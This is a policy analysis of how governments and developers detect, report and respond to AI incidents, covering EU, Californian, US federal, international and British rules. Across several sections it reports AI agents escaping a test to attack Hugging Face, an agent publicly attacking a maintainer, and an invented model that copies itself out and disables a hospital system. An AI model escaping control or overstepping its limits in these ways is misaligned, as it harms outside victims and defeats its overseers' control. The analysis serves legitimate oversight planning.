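A company that signs must write a safety framework that divides each main risk into tiers. The framework must cover four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company chooses the tiers, but it must define them by what a model can do, make them measurable and include at least one that its model has not yet reached. It must also describe the safeguards each tier would need and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. OpenAI has set tiers for the same four risks in its Frontier Governance Framework. METR (2025) published an example framework for other developers to adapt, but warned that it did not believe the text would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

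The company must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and may draw on forecasts made jointly with other developers. It must explain its assumptions and how uncertain they are.

Suppose a developer's best model is in the second tier for cyberattacks. The developer estimates a 15% chance of having a third-tier model within six months and a 50% chance within a year, and the filters that the third tier requires take six months to build. In the invented cost-loss example, such filters were worth building once the probability passed 10%, so this developer should start now. The Code requires the developer to make a forecast, but the estimate alone does not oblige it to start, because the Code attaches no budget, hiring plan or deadline to any particular probability.

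Another rule in the Code is closer to a forecast trigger. If a company can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable, it must act before going further, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting the release. But the company decides what is acceptable, and the Code does not define "soon".

The company has to review its framework at least once a year, or earlier if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. OpenAI went from its first High model in cybersecurity to its first Critical one in seven months, so a forecast revised only at the annual review could be badly out of date. The company sends the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It has to publish a summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so outsiders may never be able to compare the forecast with what happened.

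### Deadlines for reporting an incident in Europe

The Code also sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident. They run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
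| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company has longer to report a death than a stolen model, which makes sense if the purpose is to contain the damage, because a thief can keep copying the weights as long as nobody acts. After the first report, the company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after resolving it.

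The rule in the second row partly fills a gap that Gomez and colleagues found in the AI Act, which defines a serious incident by harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. Under the Code, a signatory has to report the theft of its model weights even if nobody has used them yet.

### The scientific panel and the Commission's powers

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, a panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules. The panel must state the facts and its reasons, and name a contact at the developer.

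The Commission can then decide whether to investigate. It has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has confirmed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

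"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of evidence, which suits an alert that leads only to an investigation. But unlike the Bangladesh flood protocol, Article 90 has no second trigger for costlier action. It specifies no deadline for the Commission's decision and no finding that would automatically lead to a restriction. The panel also depends on the Commission for information, because it cannot demand a developer's documents itself.

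It is unclear whether the panel has ever issued an alert. Article 90 does not require anyone to publish one, so the lack of an announcement would prove little.

The Act is also aimed at models that a company places on the European market. It may not have covered the research model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release that model.

### What California already requires

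*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, compares nine sets of rules up to June 2026 and finds that the EU covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

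SB 53's definition of an incident matters more than its deadline. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to Gomez and colleagues, an incident counts without confirmed harm only if a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls. The behaviour must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the law excludes evaluations designed to bring such behaviour out. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test designed to bring out their hacking skills, and lawyers could dispute whether the exclusion applies, since the test may not have been designed to make them escape.

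In November 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency recommended stricter rules in its report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) reports that the proposal would cut the ordinary deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and keep the 24-hour deadline for imminent catastrophic risks. The table shows what each deadline would have meant for the two sets of breaches that came to light in July 2026, had it applied to them.

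| Rule | OpenAI, counting from 20 July | Anthropic, counting from 24 July |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, 15 days | 4 August | 8 August |
| EU Code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | 25 July | 29 July |
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | 23 July | 27 July |
| California's proposal, 48 hours | 22 July | 26 July |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, so none of these deadlines would have brought the victim earlier news. Under the 48-hour rule, Anthropic would have had to report its incidents to California a day before it first tried to contact the organisations affected. That would have been a small improvement, because a reporting deadline cannot start until somebody at the company looks for incidents, and the earliest of these had gone unnoticed for about three months.

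### A power to order a shutdown

The report also recommends giving California the power to order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it in 2024. According to CSIS, this was one of the bill's most controversial provisions, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included it. The recommendations Newsom has now published go further than SB 1047 because the state itself could order a shutdown. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) justifies the change by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

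To order a shutdown, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once. The developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it, but would have to obey in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

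The developer would still have the first responsibility for containing a problem. Al Bayan reports that the state would step in only if the danger was grave and the company could not or would not act. To make a shutdown order workable, developers would have to prepare procedures with their cloud providers for stopping training, disabling agents and cutting off access. Independent technical bodies would test these procedures regularly, partly to check that a model could not resist the shutdown or copy itself to other servers.

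The tests may be the most useful part of the plan, because they could reveal forgotten copies of a model, like the one OpenAI overlooked in July, even if the state never issues an order. According to the report, a shutdown will not reach every model, because nobody can easily disable one already running on independent servers. An order would therefore do little about an open-weight model that people have downloaded.

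Another recommendation would let the state cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Companies would have to disclose how much computing power they give to automated research. This would be a useful early indicator, because officials could see the amount rising before any test had shown a dangerous capability. But the amount of computing power does not measure how much the research achieves, and companies could dispute which computing work counts as automated.

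All of this is still a proposal, and California's legislature would have to pass a law to create the shutdown power. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he intends to work with legislators on this. Newsom has already signed two related laws, one on independent organisations that verify AI safety and one on a register of AI auditors.

### Vague triggers and powers that never end

In October, a month before California published its report, the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, warned about emergency powers over AI. Its commentary raises the right objections. Many state emergency laws cover almost any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. A governor who declares an emergency can often suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. A frightened public could tempt a governor to use these powers against AI before there was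 a real emergency.

The Cato Institute wants three limits in particular on governors' emergency powers. A governor should need objective findings to declare an emergency, for instance from a technical body independent of the company involved. The declaration should lapse unless the legislature approves it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal should require a new vote and new evidence. Legislators should also list the powers available for AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping ones. Several states restricted their governors' powers in this way after the COVID-19 pandemic, but only after governors had used them and the debate had become partisan.

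California's proposal meets the last demand fairly well. It covers one kind of order against one kind of danger, and officials would have to use the mildest measure that worked. A state without such a law might have to rely on the broad powers that worry the Cato Institute, which is a good reason to write a narrow law in advance.

The trigger is weaker because, although "compelling evidence" is a high standard, two officials could disagree about whether a given test result meets it. Suppose a developer's own tests suggest that an unreleased model could break into most hospital networks, but the model has attacked nobody and only the developer has seen the results. The Cato Institute argues that an internal warning like this should not be enough without independent scrutiny. That is reasonable for a long shutdown, but in the first hours the developer's evidence may be the only evidence available.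 California could accept such evidence for a first order lasting a few days and require an independent finding to extend it. The verification organisations in its plan would be well placed to provide that finding, because they would have access to the models and send regulators their unredacted results.

The rule for ending an order has the opposite weakness, because officials may keep putting off the decision to lift it, as they did with the orange alerts at American airports. Requiring them to lift the order when the danger has passed still suits AI better than setting a fixed end date. Court review gives the developer some protection, and a regular vote would add more, because the official would have to keep producing evidence for the order. The two rules can be combined by requiring officials to check on set dates whether the danger still justifies the order.

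### Federal review before release

The federal government has no general law of this kind. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary review of new frontier models (Executive Order 14409). MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licences or approval.

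A group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) drew up the details of the testing framework. The White House finalised them in August but had not released them a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government should review models with advanced cyber skills, but objects that outsiders cannot tell what would trigger a review or how it might end. She points to the old export rules on encryption, for which the government published the key lengths that made a product subject to control but kept its assessment methods secret. It could publish a similar threshold for AI models.

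Semafor's *View* is less critical of the secrecy, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe and the review mainly gives the government an early look at new capabilities. Officials' good reasons for hiding what they learn about cyberattacks don't justify hiding what triggers a review. A developer that knows which capability leads to a review can budget for one, and a hospital that knows a review is under way can start preparing before the model comes out.

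The US government has also shown that it can stop a model without a new law. On 12 June it used export controls to block non-citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. De Mooy describes the result as a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models. California proposes to specify in advance what evidence such an order needs, how a company can challenge it and when it ends. The federal order was faster to arrange because officials already had the power, but export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, so they are a poor fit for a danger that an American user, or the model itself, could cause.

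The review also has a small staff. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, recently renamed from CAISI to CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. By comparison, Anthropic offered defenders up to $100 million in credits for a single model. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Officials have asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Some critics fear political interference with the findings, while others hope the link to the White House will bring in more money.

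A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would make the review compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA access before a first release or a major change. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations, but they could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

That exception protects companies from endless delay, but it also makes the safeguard depend on the size of the NSA's team. If one team needs 60 days for each model, it can review about six a year. If developers submit twelve, half of them could reach the public without a finished review. A legislature that sets such a deadline therefore has to fund enough reviewers to meet it.

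### Hazard levels within six months

In the same month, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a common federal scale for dangerous models. The document names no author or organisation and its publisher is unclear, so its claim to rest on "decades of national security expertise" warrants some caution. The proposal can still be judged on its merits.

The scale would follow the hazard categories that the Department of Energy uses for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together set the levels and the safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, with a plan for putting them into practice. Federal examiners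 would work inside the leading companies, as bank supervisors work inside banks, and would have full access to the companies' models and facilities.

Under the company frameworks, each developer writes its own thresholds and can change them shortly before they apply. A common scale would remove that weakness. It would also let a hospital or a foreign government understand a warning without learning what OpenAI means by High or Google by a critical capability level. The examiners are just as important, because without them the agencies would still learn a model's level from the company that wants to sell it.

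Six months is fast for agencies that have to agree with one another, but slow compared with AI progress. If time horizons double every four months, models will be able to complete tasks nearly three times as long by the time the agencies publish the levels. Agencies could allow for this by defining levels above anything models can do when drafting begins. Testing the levels against past incidents is sensible, but it can't show whether the top level is set correctly, because no incident has reached it.

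The proposal does not say what the government itself would do when a model reached a higher level. Companies would have to strengthen their safeguards, but no agency would receive money or staff to warn hospitals or prepare for an attack. In this respect it resembles the companies' own safety frameworks, although the thresholds would be set by a body better suited to the task.

None of the federal proposals is law. Tam's *United States*, a late-November overview for businesses, lists pending bipartisan bills with compulsory audits, incident reports and ways to suspend dangerous systems. The accord that the heads of leading AI companies signed with Trump in September is voluntary. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but the Associated Press expects them to struggle, because legislation moves slowly and Trump resists anything that might hold the industry back (*Beyond Nvidia,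 Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

### Sorting incidents for an international response

A model that escapes from a company in California can attack a hospital in Poland, and the Polish government would not learn about it through state law or a federal review. Gomez and colleagues designed their April 2026 criteria for such cases. Officials would work through eight questions in sequence to decide how to handle an incident. They would escalate it if countries need to coordinate, issue an alert if sharing information or offering help is enough, and otherwise discard it.

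| Step | Question | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a cause? | If not, discard |
| 2 | Does an existing law exclude this kind of incident, such as military use? | If so, discard |
| 3 | Did it involve help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen weights or a developer's loss of control? | If so, escalate at once |
| 4 | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? | If so, assess them together |
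| 5 | What kind of harm has happened, and is it severe? | Severe harm can lead to escalation |
| 6 | Does containing it require other countries? | Needed, with severe harm, to escalate |
| 7 | Would permanent damage in one country affect others? | Adds weight to the case for escalation |
| 8 | Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness others may share? | If so, alert |

The team tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, including two Russian propaganda operations and an espionage campaign in which hackers linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code. Two led to alerts: an exposed database and an AI coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer after he rejected its work. The team discarded the remaining three.

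One of the discarded cases shows how the first step can fail. Indian authorities had broken up an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Investigators often need weeks to find out what a suspect asked a chatbot. If officials set a case aside until they know, they miss the period when warning other countries would help most. A temporary category for cases with a plausible but unproven AI link would be safer.

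The exercise identified four flaws in rules that cause officials to miss incidents. The first is waiting for confirmed harm, as SB 53's rule on stolen weights does. The second is judging every incident separately. At the peak, users of xAI's Grok were making about 6,700 sexual images an hour of people who had not consented. A single image might count as moderate harm, but the total harm was far worse. European banks already have to combine technical failures that share a cause when deciding whether to report them, and step 4 applies the same idea to AI.

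The third mistake is setting a threshold that nobody can use. The AI Act counts breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, but developers cannot easily detect these in their data. SB 53's figures are clear, but so high that a breach harming 10,000 people could fall below them. The EU's rules for financial firms are more practical because they combine several measures, such as whether a failure affects more than 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours or reaches two or more member states.

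The fourth mistake is to look for a single event when the harm is continuous. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. A rule triggered whenever such harm exists would be triggered constantly and soon become meaningless, so Gomez and colleagues would respond only to an unusual change in the rate. If the rate rose from 0.07% to 0.09%, about 140,000 more people would be affected each week, which would justify an urgent investigation. But companies measure these problems differently, and most have published only occasional snapshots, so nobody yet knows the normal rate across the industry.

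The results for psychological harm and the sexual images are also less secure than the count of five escalations suggests. Neither reached the severe level in any single category under the scale's numerical descriptions. The team escalated each because of its combined harm across categories, which seems right, but another group could have followed the numbers and reached a different answer.

If these criteria had been in force in July 2026, the Hugging Face breach would probably have gone straight to escalation at step 3, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents. The failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May looks like an alert under step 8. But in both cases, only OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. Gomez and colleagues consider this the main argument for compulsory reporting, since developers usually see the danger first and have the least reason to tell anyone. The near-miss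 reports that federal agencies recommended in October are voluntary.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Two weeks later, Senator Maria Cantwell called in her AI plan for "a secure channel with China like the Soviet era red phone", for incidents or failures of control that could threaten either country (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*).

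Such a channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Beijing might think the US government had attacked. An early call could explain what had happened and help the Chinese operator find the agents. But a call would also reveal that an American model had escaped, and perhaps how, so officials will be tempted to wait until they are certain. The two governments could make such delays harder by agreeing in advance on a short list of events that always require a call. The three events in step 3 would be a reasonable start, although neither government is likely to report stolen weights if it suspects the other of the theft.

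The American official on the phone also has to know about the incident. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report it to California's emergency office, which may pass the report to the federal government but has no deadline for doing so. Chinese officials could therefore find the intruders in China's networks well before American officials had anything to tell them.

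## The United Kingdom and planning that does not depend on a forecast

A government needs people, equipment and legal powers ready before it learns that a foreign AI model is loose in its networks. Governments usually decide what to have ready by ranking risks by likelihood and potential damage. The United Kingdom does this in its National Security Risk Assessment, which is the basis for its public National Risk Register.

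An influenza pandemic topped the register from 2008 to 2020. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the resulting preparations did not allow for a disease that could spread from people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did. The ranking was not far wrong, since a pandemic did arrive, but officials erred by planning for one particular disease. A later review recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios.

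The assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. Mengesha and colleagues take these limits from works published in 2018 and 2021, so they may have changed. A once-in-100,000-years event that killed all 69 million people in Britain would cause about 690 deaths a year on average, a loss that would still count under the cost-loss rule. The two-year limit probably matters more for AI, since some forecasts put the likelihood of AI disasters well above the minimum. If officials consider a danger only when it is two years away, a laboratory that takes three years to build will not be ready in time.

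The register treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a slow pressure rather than a sudden emergency. The only existing route for preparing for an AI emergency is therefore the National Capabilities Assessment, which tests how well the government can respond to crises in general. In 2026 it covered all 23 of the UK's response capabilities, but it has no set of AI scenarios to test them against. Mengesha and colleagues wrote their August 2026 paper to provide a way to build such a set.

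### Scenarios, capabilities and ratings

Capability-based planning comes from defence. Planners imagine many different crises and work out what a government would need to be able to do in each, without first deciding which crisis is most likely. Mengesha and colleagues apply it to four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, the use of AI in biology, and the use of AI in cyberattacks.

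For each class, the team chooses three questions with two possible answers each. For loss of control, these are whether few or many people have the capability, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. The other classes use questions such as whether anyone intended the outcome and whether a person approved the decisive step. Three questions give eight combinations per class, so four classes allow 32 scenarios. The team's library has 28, or 29 by another count in the paper.

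Spreading the scenarios out in this way makes the planners' choices visible. American officials once built a national list of capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, and this skewed the list towards terrorism.

The team describes each capability as an action and a target, such as "contain" and "computing power", and lists 65 of them. For every pairing of a capability with a scenario, a rater first answers three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

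- Does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

The rater then scores the capability's effectiveness and side effects, each from 1 to 3. For effectiveness, 1 means the capability makes no noticeable difference and 3 means it changes the course of the crisis. For side effects, 1 means it takes only money and effort, and 3 means it causes harm that lasts for years or falls on people who had been in little danger.

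All of these ratings depend on timing. The rater finds the earliest moment when the government would need the capability, know enough to use it and be able to reach the target, then scores the capability's effects from that moment. The question about improvising applies to the last moment before delay makes the capability less effective or more harmful.

### One scenario worked through

The following scenario and its ratings are invented. An unreleased model copies itself out of its developer's systems, and the developer tells the government on Monday. By Tuesday investigators have traced the copies to two British cloud companies. By Friday they have spread to nine companies in four countries, and one copy has disabled a hospital group's appointment system. In the team's scheme, this is a loss of control with the capability in few hands, tangible harm and no self-improvement.

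On Monday the government would want to cut off the servers but would not yet know where they are. It could cut them off on Tuesday at the earliest, and by Friday cutting off two companies would achieve little. If officials had neither the legal power to give the order nor a list of whom to call, they could not arrange both in those three days.

| Capability | Can the government improvise it? | Does the response fail without it? | Effectiveness | Side effects |
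|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off the rented servers | No | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| Put one body in charge | Yes | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Act jointly with other governments | No | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Warn the public | Yes | No | 1 | 2 |

The scenario requires all four. Cutting off the servers scores 2 for side effects because other customers lose service too. The government then applies a decision rule that reflects what it cares about most.

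| Rule | What a capability must have | Capabilities that pass |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Effectiveness of 2 or more, side effects of 2 or less | Servers, one body in charge, joint action |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness of 3, side effects of 2 or less | Servers |
| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness of 2 or more, side effects of 1 | One body in charge, joint action |
| Load-bearing | Effectiveness of 2 or more, and the response fails without it | Servers, one body in charge, joint action |
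| Worst-case | As for load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human survival | None, because this scenario does not |

Under the no-regret rule, the government should start work now on the power to cut off servers and on agreements with other governments, because it could not improvise either. Each capability's priority is the share of scenarios in which it passes the rule, found by repeating the exercise for every scenario.

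### A pilot with 13 capabilities

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and rated each at most twice. It judged that a government would have to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. Loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding class. Some of them needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of the 12, while biological scenarios needed few.

If a response fails when any one of 12 capabilities is missing, partial preparation achieves little. Suppose each capability has a 90% chance of working when needed, independently of the others. The chance that all 12 work is 0.9 to the power of 12, or about 28%. To reach 90% overall, each would have to work more than 99% of the time. This calculation probably overstates the problem, because a yes-or-no question cannot distinguish a response that fails completely from one that is only less effective, and real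 emergency services often manage with something missing.

Coordination, meaning mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under nearly every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model's deployment passed in 32%, more than any other capability. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the pattern holds, a government could start on coordination before deciding how much risk it will accept.

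Some of this agreement comes from how the rules are defined. They all require an effectiveness of at least 2, and two of them are stricter versions of the no-regret rule, so a capability that scores 2 in many scenarios will tend to do well under most of the rules. Only the decisive-only rule does not count a 2, and it is the one that changed the order.

The 13 capabilities also include four kinds of containment, which matter more when a model has escaped than when somebody has released a virus. A different set of capabilities might have made biology look more demanding. The same small team wrote the scenarios and rated them, and there were at most two ratings, too few to tell how much another group would disagree. The team puts little weight on the rankings. The pilot is very weak evidence about which capabilities a government should buy, though it is decent evidence that a few people can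 use the method.

### A finite budget still needs odds

No government can pay for all 65 capabilities. Suppose two of them cost the same, and one helps in 12 of the 28 scenarios while the other helps in four. If we only count scenarios, the first is three times as valuable. But if each of the second's four scenarios is five times as likely as each of the first's 12, and all are equally harmful, the second is the better purchase, by 20 to 12 when scenarios are weighted by likelihood.

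Counting scenarios without weights treats them all as equally important. This is a view about likelihood, and few officials would defend it. Unweighted counting also lets whoever writes the library influence the budget, because adding cyber scenarios raises the priority of cyber defences. Mengesha and colleagues accept that the library's make-up acts as a hidden weighting, but they leave out explicit weights because these would bring back the predictions they want to avoid.

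The objection is correct, but most spending decisions need much less than a full forecast. In the example, officials only have to judge whether a scenario in the second group is more than three times as likely as one in the first. Experts who disagree widely about when dangerous AI will arrive may still agree on this comparison, because a later arrival would often delay the scenarios in both groups.

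For cheap measures, even this comparison is unnecessary. Mengesha and colleagues recommend first naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking that officials have working contacts with developers, cloud companies and foreign regulators. These steps cost so little that the cost-loss rule supports them at almost any probability. Probability matters much more for expensive measures such as a new laboratory or a large permanent team.

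The ratings also leave out price, and the method does not specify when a government should start paying for a capability. The team calls this a deliberate choice and a real limit. A government that used the method would still need triggers for its more expensive preparations.

### Who raises the alarm

Three earlier proposals deal more directly with how a government would learn of an AI emergency and begin to respond. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Governments and companies had not even agreed on which abilities or warning signs to look for. Detection depended mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few outside checks.

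Somani and colleagues want governments to agree on a definition and criteria for detection, consider compulsory reporting and protect whistleblowers. They want developers to write and rehearse escalation procedures and to prepare containment measures that work fast, because containment may fail once an AI system controls substantial resources, as in the invented scenario between Tuesday and Friday. OpenAI's staff still lacked a clear threshold the following summer, in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

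*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an older American study, concentrated on getting information from the companies. It examined how the federal government would cope with an AI system that escapes control, a foreign theft of model weights, and users who bypass a public model's safeguards to make a biological weapon. In the first scenario, a new model speeds up its developer's research tenfold and tests show dangerous abilities. Some employees are worried but don't know whom in government to tell.

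Their remedies included regular government interviews with employees, a hotline with trained staff, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. They also proposed an emergency unit to forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers. Some of their ideas, such as emergency drills and outside evaluators working inside companies, have since become mainstream. But a company can change the terms on which it admits evaluators, while a government inspector with legal backing would not depend on the company's goodwill.

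*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes the most exact trigger. Before releasing a frontier system to the public, its developer would have to write a "national security case", a kind of safety case that breaks the argument into claims with evidence for each. Any event that weakens one of those claims would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report to a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering it.

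Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help a programmer with no security training find and exploit a flaw in realistic software. A student with no such training then uses the model to do this in a university exercise. Nobody is harmed, but the claim is now weaker, so the developer must report the event. Under California's SB 53, the same event would probably not count as an incident.

After a report, the agency could coordinate emergency containment, investigate with extensive access to the system, and require all relevant developers to fix the weakness it found. Ortega models these powers on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. The power to require fixes would have been useful in July 2026, when Anthropic searched its past tests voluntarily.

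The trigger has weaknesses too. The developer writes the claims, and a vague claim is hard to weaken. The trigger also sets no minimum for how much a claim must be weakened, so every new jailbreak might qualify, and an agency with a small staff could receive more reports than it can handle. A severity score would help it sort them. A larger gap is that the regime covers only publicly released systems, which leaves out the research model in the Hugging Face breach. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write national security cases for internal use as well, and the incidents of 2026 are a strong reason to require them to do so.

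### Britain's measures of October 2026

Reporting rules are of little use unless the agency that receives the reports can act on them. On 12 October 2026 the British government promised to build some of that ability. In a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the AI minister announced a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents (Narayan, 2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine, the digital department, the NCSC and AISI will develop ways to contain such incidents.

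Narayan also promised wider use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems, building on the faster patching already achieved. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two pilots helped find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes these only as potential vulnerabilities that the pilots identified.

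Three ministers, responsible for AI, cybersecurity and security, will lead this work together. Shared leadership may suit a programme of repairs, but it would work poorly in an emergency in which somebody has to decide within hours whether to cut off a service. Mengesha and colleagues propose naming one lead institution for each kind of crisis. A House of Lords committee has asked for a cabinet minister dedicated to national resilience, according to ITPro's *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance*.

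The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, objected that the announcement bound nobody. Its public policy lead, Nuala Polo, told ITPro that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Incident reporting was still only under consideration, and it might apply to the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of any incident, but not to AI companies. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), a law firm's summary, is similarly tentative, reporting that the government will "explore" changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and "look at" near misses.

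Polo's criticism was fair at the time, because the planned response to AI agents did not yet have a trigger or a stated action. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that a week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to the bill to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry are to follow.

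Commentators disagree about how much power the new clause would give. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warns of very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Miller, of the company HelmGuard, thinks the clause is too narrow. In *Cyber security*, he describes it as a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and says near misses would still be reported voluntarily, if at all. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Both descriptions could be right if wide powers of inspection begin only after an incident. In that case the clause partly answers Polo, but the government would still have no right to be told about an event like the failed escape attempt at OpenAI on 8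 May.

The firmest commitment of the month was new funding. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on 24 October the government announced an extra £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The lab is a good example of spending that does not depend on an AI forecast because, if it works, it should help against natural epidemics as well as those started with a model's help.

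### Testers without models

AISI has more than 100 technical specialists but no legal power to require developers to provide a model. Developers work with it voluntarily, as a parliamentary committee noted in a report covered by ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Some of that cooperation stopped in September 2026.

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first letting AISI test it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a committee chair in Parliament that nobody outside the United States had access. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Politico, cited by ITPro, the White House had asked both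 companies to withhold these models from AISI until American authorities had tested them.

The reason AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 is less certain. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes this to the White House's request as well, while NDTV Profit cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. The interruption was also only partial, since AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

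On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI could again test new American models before release, and its staff had begun work on Gemini 4 Argon. The Telegraph credited his lobbying for the change. Almost six weeks had passed since the release of Mythos 5.1. AISI had the same expert staff throughout, but they could not warn the government about a model they had never seen. A government cannot use a trigger that depends on test results if it has no access to the model.

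An audit of British capabilities in August would have found that the country could test frontier models before release, but by late September it could test only some of them. Mengesha and colleagues map what a crisis demands and leave each country's actual capacity to a separate audit. That audit would need to check who can withdraw access to models as well as how many specialists the government employs. The extra £120 million does not remove Britain's dependence on those who can withdraw access. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

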